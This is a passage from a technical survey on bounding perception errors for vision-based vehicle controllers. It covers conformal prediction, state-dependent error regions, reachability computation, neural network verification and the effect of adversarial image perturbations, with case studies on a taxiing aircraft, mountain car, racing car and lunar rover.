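| 7 | 99.29% | 139 | 10th-largest |
| 10 | 99.5% | 199 | 7th-largest |
| 50 | 99.9% | 999 | the largest |
| 100 | 99.95% | 1,999 | infinite |

With ten regions and exactly 199 trajectories, the bound in each region is the largest error recorded there, so a single bad run can make it far too loose. Separate bounds for offset and heading double the number of quantiles and raise the minimum to 399 trajectories. If every point on the sensitivity map's 12,710-state grid were its own region, the minimum would be 254,199. Regional bounds from recorded data are therefore much coarser than a map from verification.

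Trajectories that never enter a region can be counted as having zero error there. The proof still holds, since they cannot exceed a bound that applies only inside the region. But if 3 of 1,000 trajectories enter a region and the required coverage is 99.5%, the quantile is zero, and the guarantee holds only because a new vehicle will rarely go there. Counting only the trajectories that enter the region avoids this zero bound, but then each of ten regions needs 199 such trajectories.

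### Where to put the boundaries

Good region boundaries separate states with large errors from states with small ones. Waite and colleagues choose boundaries to keep later reachability calculations tight. In their objective, each recorded state contributes its region's bound multiplied by the region's share of all recorded states, so the bound of a region with twice as many recorded states counts four times as much. The better of their two versions also gives early errors more weight, because they enlarge every later reachable set. It does this by multiplying each contribution at time step $t$ by $0.9^t$, which falls to about a tenth after 22 steps.

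The objective jumps when a boundary crosses a recorded state, so gradients are of little use. Waite and colleagues restrict the regions to boxes and use a genetic algorithm, which keeps the better half of the candidate partitions and replaces the rest by combining and randomly changing the ones it kept. They choose the boundaries with 500 trajectories and compute the bounds from another 1,500. Reusing the same trajectories would make the bounds look tighter than they are, because the search fitted the boundaries to those errors.

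Their test case is mountain car, a standard problem in which an underpowered car must swing back and forth to climb out of a valley. A network estimates the car's position from a greyscale image of 400 by 600 pixels, and the controller receives the true speed. Positions range from −1.2 to 0.6, and the initial interval of possible positions is 0.02 wide. The entries below show the widest interval at any of 90 steps, at 95% confidence.

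| Regions | Equal regions | Optimised regions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.939 | |
| 2 | 0.883 | 0.456 |
| 3 | 0.406 | 0.203 |
| 4 | 0.230 | 0.168 |
| 5 | 0.520 | 0.163 |
| 6 | 0.251 | 0.154 |
| 7 | 0.203 | 0.115 |

With a uniform bound, the car could be anywhere within more than half the track. Dividing the track into equal parts helps, but five parts do much worse than four, presumably because the new boundaries are badly placed. Waite and colleagues compared these results with a method that sets a bound for each time step instead of each region. Its widest interval was 0.225, about twice as wide as the best regional result.

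Part of that advantage came from a weak baseline. The extended study, *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025), tuned the time-based method with more data, which reduced that method's widest interval to 0.177. The study also added a one-tenth-scale racing car that estimates its position relative to a reference path from 21 laser range readings. The regions for the car divide the track in two dimensions. Set sizes in this table are totals over all time steps.

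| | Total set size | Trajectories within the error bounds | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car, 7 regions | 4.360 | 95.2% | 256 h |
| Mountain car, time-based | 5.508 | 94.2% | 48 h |
| Racing car, 9 regions | 2.456 m² | 97.5% | 213 h |
| Racing car, time-based | 2.469 m² | 94.6% | 196 h |

With regional bounds, the mountain-car sets are 21% smaller but take five times as long to compute, because a set that straddles a boundary has to be followed separately on each side. For the racing car, the sets differ in area by half a percent, and the guaranteed distance from the wall rises from 19.8 to 21.0 cm. Geng and colleagues describe both improvements as significant, which is a better description of the mountain-car result than of the racing-car one. The coverage figures just below 95% are consistent with chance variation for samples of this size.

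The gain is probably small because the racing cars all start close together and drive with the same throttle, so they reach the difficult corner at about the same time. A bound for each time step then captures nearly the same information as a bound for each place. Taxiing aircraft that stop for traffic would reach a poorly marked stretch at very different times, so regional bounds should have a larger advantage there.

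Geng and colleagues also let the regions share α unequally. If the errors in one region have a long tail, giving it 0.045 of the total 0.05 lowers its required coverage from 97.5% to 95.5% and may reduce its bound a lot. The other region then needs 99.5% coverage, which raises its bound only a little if its errors are all similar. In the mountain car, the unequal split reduced the total set size by 3.5% with two regions but did not reduce it with seven.

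### Stricter bounds near the edge

Besides keeping sets small, varying the confidence can put most of the allowed error probability where an error does little harm, as Suganda and Hu (2026) do in *Formation-Aware Adaptive Conformalized Perception for Safe Leader–Follower Multi-Robot Systems*. In their simulation, one robot follows another and must keep it in camera view at a distance of 0.3 to 3 m. Estimates get worse as the leader nears the edge of the image, where a small error can also make the follower lose sight of it. Suganda and Hu therefore define three regions by closeness to the view and distance limits, and allow errors above the bound with probability 1% in the riskiest region, 10% in the middle one and 45% in the safest.

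They calibrated the bounds on 450 runs and tested each method in 100 trials. A controller that ignored the errors succeeded in 4% of trials. With one bound for all states, the success rate was 23% using the safest region's bound and 73% using the riskiest region's. That larger bound still failed in many trials because it often left the safety filter with no permissible command. With the three regional bounds, the success rate was 95%.

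This argument guarantees a success rate of only 44%, compared with the 95% observed in these trials, because the union bound adds the three allowances to 56%. Suganda and Hu explain that an excessive error in the middle of the image rarely causes a failure. To guarantee 95% by the same argument, a designer would have to fit all three allowances into 5%, and could no longer give the safest region a generous one.

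The robot picks its region from the estimate, whereas Waite and colleagues define regions by the true state. Both approaches are valid without an attacker, but under attack, a false estimate near the centre of the image would select the smallest bound. The robot would then have the wrong position for the leader and too small a bound on the error.

### Smooth bounds and predicted uncertainty

A curve can replace the boxes. Leeman, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *VISION-SLS*, compress each image into a few numbers with a pretrained vision network and fit a polynomial $b(x)$ that should lie above the resulting errors. Let $r_i$ be the error at calibration state $x_i$, and $\xi_i$ the amount by which it may stick out above the curve. The fit minimises

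$$\sum_i b(x_i) + \gamma \|\beta\|^2 + \mu \sum_i \xi_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad b(x_i) \ge r_i - \xi_i, \;\; \xi_i \ge 0,$$

where β contains the polynomial's coefficients. The first term pulls the curve down, the second keeps it smooth and the third penalizes errors above it. Without the smoothing term, and if the polynomial includes a constant, about one calibration error in μ ends up above the curve. With μ = 100, for example, it follows roughly the 99th percentile of the error at each state.

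Because $b(x)$ is smooth, a trajectory planner can take it into account. In a simulated car park with an object blocking part of an overhead camera's view, the planner steered around the blocked area, where the bound is large. It reached the goal without a collision in 98.5% of 750 runs, compared with 93.5% for a planner that assumed perfect observations. When Leeman and colleagues tested the bound at 500 random states, it covered 91.4% of the errors after calibration with 50 points, 97.4% with 250 and 99% with 500 or 1,500.

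These percentages apply to individual states, not whole trajectories. If each state independently has a 1% chance of exceeding the bound, a 30-step trajectory stays within it only 74% of the time. A polynomial bound can also be too low where there are no data, and Leeman and colleagues caution that theirs is most reliable near the calibration data.

Conformal prediction can add a trajectory-wide guarantee to such a curve. The designer takes fresh trajectories, records the largest amount by which the error exceeds $b(x)$ on each, and raises the whole curve by the conformal quantile of these amounts. The raised bound still varies with the state. Since this method needs only one quantile, 19 trajectories are enough for a finite bound at 95%, compared with 199 when ten regions each need their own.

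A network can also predict its own error from each image. It then has a second output σ, the expected size of the error, and training minimises

$$\log \sigma + \frac{(x - \hat{x})^2}{2\sigma^2} .$$

The second term is large when σ is too small, and the first is large when σ is too big. The best value of σ² is the mean squared error on images of that kind. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, the 2025 study of runway cameras, predicts each runway point's position in the image and its uncertainty this way. A predicted σ can differ between fog and clear air at the same location, but a bound set by region of the state space cannot unless visibility is part of the state. Here too, one conformal quantile can correct the overall level of σ. If the largest ratio of error to σ on a drive stays below 2.8 with 95% probability, the bound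 is $2.8\sigma$, which is 0.28 m for an image with σ = 0.1 m and 1.4 m for one with σ = 0.5 m.

### Contracts for a perception system

A *perception contract* specifies, for each true state $x$, the set $M(x)$ of outputs that the perception system may produce there. $M(x)$ must contain every output that occurs at $x$ in the specified range of conditions, and the controller must keep the vehicle safe for every output the contract allows. A vehicle in motion needs the inverse, $M^{-1}(y)$, which is the set of states that could have produced the output $y$ it has just received.

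In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026), a car follows another using two networks, one that finds the lane and one that finds the car ahead. Miao and colleagues estimated the reverse set with a Bayesian neural network, whose weights are random, rather than computing it from a contract. They trained the network on 5,000 pairs of outputs and true states from three hours of simulated driving in 20 kinds of weather. Running it repeatedly on one output gives a set of possible states, and the car acts as if it were in the riskiest of them.

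The 54 simulated scenarios combined three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers. All were safe with perfect perception, but only the nine in clear weather were safe with the networks alone. The correction made 33 of the other 45 safe and lengthened the drives by 2.8% on average. In each of the 12 remaining failures, the true state was outside the cloud at some point. On separate test data, the cloud contained the true state 91.2% of the time.

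The logs support this explanation, but it may be incomplete, because coverage alone does not determine safety. Nine of the 12 failures involved the same controller, a version of pure pursuit, which steers toward a point ahead on the path. Either that controller takes the car to states where the cloud is less reliable, or it is less tolerant of a miss than the other two controllers.

Choosing the riskiest state also requires that any command that is safe in that state be safe in every less risky one. This is plausible for braking, but not for steering when the cloud reaches both edges of the lane.

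### What an attack does to the guarantee

None of these experiments included an attacker. Waite and colleagues trained their network on images with altered contrast and then blurred the images during the recorded drives, which Geng and colleagues present as a test under distribution shift. But the calibration and test drives had the same blur. The guarantee from conformal prediction holds however much the training and calibration data differ, because the method only measures the errors of a finished network. It does not cover changes between calibration and use, such as an attack.

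Suppose the bound in some region is 0.3 m at 99.5% coverage, and the attacker can move the estimate by 1.28 m, as in the earlier example with 128 inputs. If the nominal error is at most 0.3 m, the attacker can make the error at least 0.98 m on every image. Coverage under this attack is zero, and collecting more clean trajectories doesn't change that.

Predicted uncertainty is no more reliable, because σ is also an output of the network. If the derivative of $\log \sigma$ with respect to each of 128 inputs is 0.5 in absolute value, a budget of 0.02 can change $\log \sigma$ by 1.28 and so divide σ by 3.6. An attacker can also use half the inputs to move the estimate by 0.64 m and the other half to nearly halve σ. If σ is 0.2 m before the attack, the bound of $2.8\sigma$ then falls from 0.56 to 0.30 m as the estimate shifts. The Bayesian network of Miao and colleagues is similarly vulnerable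 because its only input is the perception system's output. If an attack makes a dangerous state produce the output of a harmless one, the cloud forms around the harmless state.

Running an attack on each calibration image and taking the quantile of the resulting errors gives a bound for that attack only.

### Data for the nominal error, verification for the attack

Treating the two errors separately, as in the previous section, solves most of the problem. Verification bounds the error the attack adds, and the regional quantiles serve as $e_i(x)$ for the clean image. If the network predicts σ, verification can also bound σ. The largest σ over all images within the budget, $\sigma_{\max}$, is at least the clean image's σ, so $2.8\sigma_{\max}$ is a valid bound wherever $2.8\sigma$ was.

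Verification can also take place during calibration. For a recorded image with true state $x$, let $l_i$ and $u_i$ be the verified limits of the estimate under every perturbation within the budget. No attack can then cause an error larger than

$$\max(u_i - x_i,\; x_i - l_i).$$

The designer uses this value in place of the recorded error, takes the largest one per trajectory and region, and computes the conformal quantile as before. The resulting bound covers every attack within the budget, including untried ones. This method suits networks that take too long to verify while the vehicle is moving, but its bound is looser than one verified during the drive. Suppose the nominal error is up to 0.3 m, and the attack can shift most estimates in a region by 0.1 m but a few on nearly every drive by 2 m. The calibrated bound may then be as large as 2.3 m for every image in the region. Verification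 during the drive can keep the set to about 0.4 m either way for the images whose estimates the attack can shift by only 0.1 m.

Adversarially robust versions of conformal prediction also exist for other problems, such as a 2025 version for planning in interactive environments that Suganda and Hu cite. Leeman and colleagues describe neural network verifiers as a rigorous alternative to their fitted curve, but warn that the resulting constraints are often too conservative or not smooth enough for a planner.

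### When the attacker chooses the route

Both combinations still have a weakness in closed loop. An attack changes the estimate, which changes the steering, so the vehicle reaches places it would not otherwise have visited. The clean images from those places are genuine, but the drive is no longer exchangeable with the recorded drives. Verification cannot fix this, because the problem concerns the nominal error.

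A skid mark might cause a nominal error of 2 m over a small patch of runway. If one recorded drive in 300 crosses the patch, a 99.5% quantile may exclude the error, but an attacker who can steer the aircraft onto the patch can make it occur on every drive. The problem is worse in regions that few recorded drives enter. Geng and colleagues merge each region without data into the neighbour with the lowest bound, so the states they know least about get the most optimistic bound available. This does little harm while vehicles keep to their usual paths, but an attacker can steer them elsewhere.

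A safety filter has the same effect, since it also alters the route. Waite and colleagues require the calibration drives to use the same controller the vehicle will use later, and leave data from other controllers to future work. A designer who adds a filter after calibration should therefore record new drives with the filter active.

For a vehicle under attack, the nominal error bound must hold at every state the attacker could reach, not just on most drives. Recording images at random positions throughout each region comes closer to testing this than recording along the usual route. If 1,000 random positions show no error above 0.5 m, one can be 95% confident that the error exceeds 0.5 m in less than 0.3% of the region. On a stretch of runway 20 m wide and 100 m long, 0.3% is 6 m², enough to hold a skid mark. Ruling out larger errors in that remaining area requires knowing how fast the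 error can change between neighbouring positions, or having a geometric bound of the kind available for markings of known shape.

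## Computing reachable sets before deployment

Given an error bound for every state, a designer can compute before deployment which starting states are safe. The computation assumes that an adversary can choose any estimation error up to the bound at the vehicle's current state. It covers every path these errors can cause, including those where an attacker steers the vehicle towards places where the estimator is poor, provided the bound holds there.

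### The closed-loop Hamiltonian

Take a fixed controller $K$ that acts on the estimate $x + e$, where the error $e$ may be anything in a set $E(x)$. The vehicle then moves according to

$$\dot{x} = f(x,\, K(x+e),\, d), \qquad e \in E(x).$$

In continuous time, the value function for this controller under the worst errors and disturbances solves

$$\min\Big\{ \frac{\partial V}{\partial t} + H(x, \nabla V),\;\; c(x) - V \Big\} = 0, \qquad V(x,T) = c(x),$$

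$$H(x, \nabla V) = \min_{d,\; e \in E(x)} \nabla V \cdot f(x,\, K(x+e),\, d).$$

$H$ is the *closed-loop Hamiltonian*. The dot product of the gradient $\nabla V$ and the velocity is the rate at which the value changes along the motion. The minimum selects the error and disturbance that lower the value fastest. The term $c(x) - V$ replaces the outer minimum of the discrete-time recursion.

This equation has no maximum over commands, unlike the recursion for the maximal safe set, because the controller is fixed. Only the adversary chooses, so assuming that it knows the true state does not invalidate the result.

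RoVer-CoRe, the framework of Lin and colleagues, uses the same error set at every state. Letting the set depend on the state changes only the errors over which the minimum is taken. If the set is a box with half-widths $\bar e_i(x)$, we can write $e_i = \bar e_i(x)\, w_i$ and let the adversary choose each $w_i$ between −1 and 1. Existing software then works as long as the half-widths vary continuously. Half-widths taken from a table of regions jump at the region boundaries, but the designer can replace each jump with a short ramp that never falls below the table's values. The computation goes through the true states one by one, so it can look up the bound for each state directly.

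### When the controller is a network

For a simple steering rule, a designer can find the worst error with pen and paper. For a neural network controller, Lin and colleagues first compute a lower and an upper bound on each command over all the errors in the set. Let $U(x)$ be the box between these bounds. Then

$$H(x, \nabla V) \;\ge\; \min_{d,\; u \in U(x)} \nabla V \cdot f(x, u, d).$$

The box contains every command the controller could give at $x$, and possibly others. The adversary therefore has at least as much freedom as it would with the exact set of commands, so the computed value is never higher than the true one. Every state the method certifies is safe, but a state it doesn't certify may be safe too.

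For a continuous controller with a single command, a box with exact ends contains only commands the controller can give, because the possible commands fill the whole interval. With two commands, the box can also contain many combinations that the controller never gives. Suppose a controller turns a vehicle by setting one wheel to $1 + \delta$ m/s and the other to $1 - \delta$ m/s, with $\delta$ between −0.2 and 0.2 depending on the estimate. The box also contains 1.2 m/s for both wheels, so the analysis includes the case where the vehicle drives straight ahead 20% too fast. When this matters, Lin and colleagues suggest using a tighter shape than a box or giving the verifier more computing time.

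### Where the errors stop growing

A one-dimensional example shows how the shape of the error bound decides what is safe. The controller drives $x$ to zero but acts on an estimate with an error of at most $E(x)$, which is the same on both sides of zero:

$$\dot{x} = -k(x + e), \qquad |e| \le E(x).$$

The interval from $-r$ to $r$ is *invariant* if the state can never leave it. At the upper end the velocity is $-k(r+e)$, which is positive only if $e$ is below $-r$. The adversary can push the state out there only if the error bound $E(r)$ exceeds $r$, so the interval is invariant when $E(r) \le r$. This condition does not depend on the gain $k$, because a faster controller also follows false estimates faster.

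With the bound $E(x) = 0.1 + 0.5|x|$, the smallest invariant interval has $r = 0.2$. The bound's largest value between −1 and 1 is 0.6. A designer who used 0.6 for every state would get $r = 0.6$, an interval three times as wide.

With $E(x) = 0.1 + 1.2|x|$, no interval is invariant. The allowed error exceeds $|x|$ at every state, so the adversary can always push the state farther from zero, where larger errors are possible. For $k = 1$ per second, the adversary can move the state from 0 to 1 in 5.5 s.

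A state-dependent error bound improves most on a uniform one when large errors occur only near the edge of the safe region. Suppose the system fails beyond $|x| = 0.7$, and the error is at most 0.1 up to $|x| = 0.5$ and at most 0.8 farther out. With a uniform bound of 0.8, no starting state can be certified as safe, because an error that large could push the state past 0.7 from anywhere. With the state-dependent bound, every starting state up to $|x| = 0.5$ is safe indefinitely, because the vehicle never reaches the states with large errors.

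### Taxiing with recorded errors

Lin and colleagues applied RoVer-CoRe to the taxiing aircraft with its ordinary controller. They ran the network on a test set of simulated runway images, recorded its errors in offset and heading, and drew boxes that contained a chosen share of those errors, called the coverage. For each box, they computed the backward reachable tube over 20 s.

The steering rule is simple enough for an exact Hamiltonian. The steering angle is $a\hat p + b\hat\theta$, and the turning rate is its tangent, which only ever increases with the angle. The worst offset error is therefore always one end of its range:

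$$e_p^* = -\,\mathrm{sign}(\beta a)\, \bar e_p ,$$

where β is the derivative of the value with respect to heading. The worst heading error has the same form with $b$ in place of $a$. (The paper prints "sin" instead of "sign".)

An aircraft that starts on the centreline, pointing straight ahead, is safe up to a coverage of 0.9968, but the original controller is unsafe at 0.997. These coverages differ by two errors in ten thousand, so the result depends on a few extreme images. Coverage is also measured per image. At ten images a second and with independent errors, a 20-second run would stay inside the 0.9968 box only 53% of the time.

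Lin and colleagues then varied the two gains and computed the value at the starting state for each pair. Some pairs were safe at 0.997. A controller that reacted too strongly to the offset overcorrected and left the runway. One that reacted too strongly to the heading drifted off course while the estimate showed it aligned.

A linearized model explains both failures. For small angles, the aircraft behaves like a damped oscillator around the centreline. If it overshoots by a fraction $q$ when it corrects an offset, the largest offset that bounded errors can cause is

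$$\frac{1+q}{1-q}\,\Big(\bar e_p + \frac{b}{a}\,\bar e_\theta\Big).$$

The term in brackets is the effect of constant errors, and the factor in front is how much the adversary multiplies that effect by switching the errors' signs in time with the oscillation. With the ordinary gains, $q$ is 0.4%, and each degree of heading error has the same effect as 0.59 m of offset error.

| Gains | Errors up to 1 m and 5° | Errors up to 4 m and 2° |
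|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.0 m | 5.2 m |
| Offset gain four times as large | 2.7 m | 6.7 m |
| Heading gain twice as large | 6.9 m | 6.4 m |

A large offset gain helps when the heading error dominates but hurts when the offset error dominates. The best pair of gains therefore depends on the error bounds, and a designer who tunes the gains assuming accurate estimates may pick the wrong pair.

### What a state-dependent bound could change

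RoVer-CoRe uses the same taxiing error bounds over the whole runway, even though the errors vary along it. Chakraborty and Bansal (2022), in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, had already studied the same aircraft, network and controller. They rendered an image at each of about a million grid states, recorded the resulting command, and computed the reachable tube from these commands. They did not attack the images, so the errors in their study are nominal.

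The errors were largest when the aircraft was near the edge of the runway and pointed away from the centre, so that little of the runway was in view. The unsafe states had much the same pattern. More of them lay on the right, because the camera on the right wing sees less of the runway from there.

Some failures had local causes. About 110 m along the runway, the network mistook a side marking for the centreline and steered the aircraft off the edge. When Chakraborty and Bansal painted over the marking in the images, the aircraft stayed on the runway. At night the marking was too dark to cause this error, and the unsafe set at 110 m was smaller than in the morning. At 190 m the unsafe set was larger at night, because the centreline was no longer clearly visible in images from near the left edge. Random simulation needed 145 runs on average to find the marking failure once.

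This suggests that a state-dependent bound could certify the aircraft well beyond a coverage of 0.9968, though Lin and colleagues did not test it. If most of the extreme errors come from states near the edge, an aircraft that starts on the centreline might never encounter them, as in the one-dimensional example.

Computing a separate bound for each place could also change a verdict from safe to unsafe. With a coverage of 0.9968, the uniform box leaves out 0.32% of the recorded errors. If those errors all come from one place, the box fails to contain the error for nearly every image there, whereas a bound computed for that place would include them. Chakraborty and Bansal's tube cannot replace such a bound, because it uses only one image per state. Neither study includes an attacker. To add one, a designer would enlarge the nominal error at each state by the verified sensitivity there.

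### A rover in the dark

Lin and colleagues' other case is a lunar rover based on a NASA concept for driving long distances during the lunar night. The rover drives at 1 m/s among obstacles and tracks its movement by camera, with an error that grows over time in the dark. Turning on the headlights resets the error to zero but uses a lot of energy. After $t$ seconds without lights, the error bound is $0.1t$ metres in each position coordinate and $0.02t$ radians in heading, or 0.5 m and nearly 6° after five seconds.

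Lin and colleagues analyzed two controllers, a planner that plans a short path ahead at every step and a neural network trained to imitate it. For the planner, they computed the range of commands by checking every case on a grid. For the network, they used the verifier α,β-CROWN, which took about 30 minutes for 100 million combinations of state and time. Solving for the value function took another 20 seconds. The network had larger unsafe sets than the planner, partly because it imitates the planner imperfectly and partly because the verifier's bounds are loose.

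They also simulated 10,000 runs with random errors from each grid state. The simulations missed many of the unsafe states because random errors mostly cancel out, unlike the adversary's. The result had already settled after 1,000 runs per state, so more sampling would not have helped.

The tubes also show when to switch on the lights. With the lights always on, the unsafe states are the same as for a rover with perfect estimates. Lin and colleagues treated this set as the failure set and computed, for each state, the earliest time at which growing errors could drive the rover into it. The rover can keep its lights off until then. In their examples, a rover following this rule stayed safe when it started from states that had led to collisions in the dark. The lights had to come on slightly earlier with the network than with the planner.

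### Following sets or solving on a grid

Most tools for neural network controllers represent the reachable set as a geometric shape and move it forward step by step, instead of computing a value function. Lin and colleagues compared their method with one such tool, NNV 2.0, on a rover with a single round obstacle, using the same network and fixed errors of 0.5 m and 0.1 rad. The volumes are in m²·rad.

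| Time horizon | RoVer-CoRe | NNV 2.0 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 27.4 | 50.9 | 1.9 |
| 1.0 s | 39.9 | 94.9 | 2.4 |
| 1.5 s | 58.1 | 162.2 | 2.8 |
| 2.0 s | 82.8 | 260.9 | 3.2 |
| 2.5 s | 115.3 | 365.3 | 3.2 |

NNV encloses the set in a box after every step. The corners of the box are not reachable, but the next step starts from them too. Lin and colleagues attribute the rising ratio to the way this excess builds up. However, both tubes include the obstacle, which has a radius of 1 m and accounts for 19.7 of each volume. Without it, the ratio is 4.1 at half a second and between 3.6 and 3.8 from one second on, so the excess is large but doesn't grow relative to the true set over these horizons.

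NNV took 15 minutes on 24 processor cores, and RoVer-CoRe took about 27 s on a graphics card. Without the box, NNV still gave twice the volume at one second and could not compute much further ahead. However, NNV's set is guaranteed by construction to contain every reachable state, whereas RoVer-CoRe's value function is a numerical approximation on a grid. In the taxiing study, the grid points are 0.22 m apart in offset, and the solver gives no bound on the error between them. A designer should repeat the computation on a finer grid and leave a margin for any change in the result.

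### Letting a network draw the images

An error set computed from recorded images may not hold for other images. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* replaces the camera with an image generator, which draws the runway from the offset, the heading and two extra numbers. The extra numbers represent everything else that changes the image, such as the position of the dashes. The generator and the state estimator together form one network with four inputs, and a verifier can bound its output over a range of states. In effect, this produces a state-dependent error set, which contains every estimate the generated images can cause at each state.

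The study divided the offsets and headings into 16,384 cells. It used a verifier to find the lowest and highest steering angles for each cell, then used the vehicle model to find which cells the aircraft could enter next. A cell is safe if no sequence of these steps takes the aircraft off the runway. The study proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from any starting position on it if the heading error is reasonably small. For starting offsets up to 10 m and headings up to 10°, the reachable set shrank to a small region around the centreline within 16 s and stayed there.

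The proof covers only images that the generator can produce. To test how much that leaves out, the study searched for the generated image closest to each of its 10,000 training images. The worst match, near the limit of the state space, had the runway's edge line at a slightly wrong angle. The generator probably cannot produce a skid mark that is absent from the training images. A designer could cover small mismatches by also letting each generated pixel vary by as much as the worst mismatch, but the study left this to later work.

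The other limitation was that the bounds were loose. In *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-Based Neural Network Control Systems*, Cai, Fan and Bak (2025) traced this to two features of the method. It combines the range of steering angles with the range of states as if every angle could occur at every state, and it rounds the result up to whole cells after each step. Cai and colleagues put the vehicle's motion into the same calculation as the networks, which preserves the link between state and steering. They also analysed two steps at a time, which halves the number of roundings. The final set around the centreline shrank from 661 cells to 383 with the first change and to 240 with both.

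Rounding causes more error when the vehicle moves little per step. Cai and colleagues also verified a car that brakes for a stopped vehicle, using cells 0.6 m long and control steps of 0.05 s. A car moving at 0.1 m/s covers only 5 mm per step, but from the front of its cell it can reach the next one. The method must then assume that the car could be anywhere in that next cell, including at the front, so the computed set advances 0.6 m per step until it reaches the stopped vehicle.

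| Steps analysed together | Cells proved safe, of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 384 |
| 3 | 2,669 |

Simulation showed that 3,463 cells were unsafe, which leaves 3,868 undecided even with three steps. When Cai and colleagues halved the control rate, only 7.4% of the cells remained undecided, although braking less often makes the car slightly less safe. A proof can therefore fail because of the grid rather than the vehicle. The value function interpolates between grid points instead of rounding up, so it avoids this buildup of rounding error but loses the strict guarantee.

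Estornell and colleagues object that sets based on a learned generator may not contain every reachable state, so they compute the images from known geometry instead. Their method cuts the scene into objects, bounds each pixel of each object as it moves, and layers the results into one image. In a double pendulum, for example, the first arm only rotates, while the second rotates and also moves with the end of the first. The resulting sets are true outer bounds, but only for scenes made of known objects that move in known ways, which excludes a runway with changing light, wear and weather.

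### When the error depends on the route

A vehicle that combines many measurements can have different errors at the same place, so a function of position alone cannot describe its error. For example, a car estimates its position more accurately just after passing a radio beacon than after driving a long way without one.

*Estimation-Aware Reachability* deals with this by adding the estimator's uncertainty to the state. It assumes a Kalman filter or a close relative, which predicts the state from the motion model and corrects the prediction with each measurement. The filter also keeps a covariance matrix Σ, the expected size of its errors and how they are related. For one position coordinate and a known speed, the variance follows

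$$\dot{\Sigma} = q - \frac{\Sigma^2}{r},$$

where $q$ is the rate at which unpredictable motion adds uncertainty and $r$ is the strength of the measurement noise. The variance settles at $\sqrt{qr}$, so noisier measurements lead to a more uncertain estimate, but only after some time.

The value function then depends on the estimate $\hat x$ and on Σ. This restores the maximum over commands, because the controller has access to both and can choose the best command for them. The adversary controls the disturbance and the *innovation*, the difference between a measurement and its predicted value. The innovation changes the estimate, and each of its components may be up to κ standard deviations.

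The true position is uncertain, so the method enlarges the failure set. If $c$ is the distance to the obstacle, the new margin is

$$c(\hat x) - \kappa \sqrt{\lambda_{\max}(\Sigma_{pp})},$$

where $\lambda_{\max}(\Sigma_{pp})$ is the variance of the position in its most uncertain direction. With κ = 3 and a standard deviation of 0.15 m, an obstacle grows by 0.46 m on every side. It shrinks again when the filter becomes more certain, and the value function takes into account how the planned route will change Σ.

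### Against a fixed margin

The clearest test simulates a car that measures its position with a beacon whose noise variance grows with distance $d$ as $0.01 + 0.01\,d^2$. The car never measures its heading. It starts near the beacon and has to pass an obstacle with a radius of 0.5 m to reach a goal on the far side. Each row in the table covers 2,000 runs with κ = 3. Correction effort is the total amount by which the filter changed the steering over a run.

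| Safety filter | Collisions | Mean clearance | Correction effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.4% | 0.00 m | 0 |
| Treats the estimate as exact | 61.3% | 0.04 m | 0.98 |
| Fixed margin of 0.67 m | 0.15% | 0.53 m | 2.71 |
| Fixed margin of 1.47 m | 0 | 1.14 m | 5.25 |
| Covariance in the state | 0 | 0.70 m | 3.34 |

Tracking the covariance takes 36% less effort than using the 1.47 m margin, which covers the largest uncertainty anywhere. It takes more effort than using the 0.67 m margin, which fits the uncertainty at the obstacle. The 0.67 m margin failed in 3 of 2,000 runs, too few to distinguish it from a method with no failures. A designer who knows where the obstacle is can therefore do nearly as well with a single well-chosen margin. Tracking the covariance is more useful when obstacles could be anywhere.

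The other comparison uses a drone that flies past an obstacle in the worst possible wind, again with 2,000 runs per entry. If the filter treats the estimate as exact, 70.8% of the runs end in a collision.

| Safety filter | Collisions, κ = 2 | Clearance, κ = 2 | Collisions, κ = 3 | Clearance, κ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed margin, steady uncertainty | 4.20% | 0.27 m | 0.20% | 0.43 m |
| Fixed margin, largest uncertainty | 0 | 0.52 m | 0 | 0.79 m |
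| Covariance in the state | 1.55% | 0.32 m | 0 | 0.49 m |

The drone's uncertainty does not depend on its position and stays at its steady value from the start, so the first and last rows enlarge the obstacle by the same amount. The collision rate is lower in the last row mainly because the filter accounts for the adversary's control of the innovation. Corrections to the estimate can suddenly put the drone closer to the obstacle than it appeared, and a filter that allows for this acts earlier.

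### What the Gaussian guarantee leaves out

In two dimensions, the true position at any one instant is clear of the obstacle with probability at least $1 - e^{-\kappa^2/2}$, as long as the value is positive, the errors are Gaussian and the covariance is correct. This bound is 98.9% for κ = 3 and 86.5% for κ = 2.

The guarantee applies at a single instant, not over a whole trajectory. In another test, where one vehicle has to avoid a pursuer, up to 2.5% of the runs with κ = 3 ended in a collision, more than the 1.1% allowed at a single instant. The runs lasted 5 s, but the value function covered only the next 1 s, which may explain part of the difference.

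The guarantee also doesn't cover an attacker who changes pixels. If an attack shifts all the drone's position measurements by 0.5 m, the estimate also shifts by 0.5 m, which exceeds the 0.46 m margin. This filter's covariance stays the same because it doesn't depend on the measured values. Once the estimate has shifted, the innovations look normal again.

A worst-case version could replace the covariance with the width $w_t$ of the set that prediction and intersection leave. If motion adds at most $g$ per step and the set from one image has width $W(x)$, then

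$$w_{t+1} \le \min\big(w_t + g,\; W(x_{t+1})\big).$$

With $W(x)$ from verification, this version would cover every attack within the perturbation budget.

### The cost of more dimensions

A grid with 100 points per dimension has a million points for three state variables and 100 million for four. For the taxiing aircraft, Lin and colleagues solve for each value function in at most 2 s, but processing the images takes much longer. Chakraborty and Bansal needed about 6.5 hours for the aircraft with three state variables, mostly to render images and run the network on them. For an indoor robot with five state variables, they needed 6.5 days even on a coarser grid. Simulating a run from every grid state would have taken an estimated 67 days for the aircraft and about 30 years for the robot.

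Tracking the covariance makes this much worse, because it adds $n(n+1)/2$ variables for $n$ estimated quantities. The car with the beacon goes from three variables to nine, and a camera pose with six unknowns would go to 27. With only 50 points per dimension, a nine-dimensional grid takes almost 8 petabytes of memory. Tracking one width per coordinate instead adds only $n$ variables, but the car then has six, which is still too many for a fine grid.

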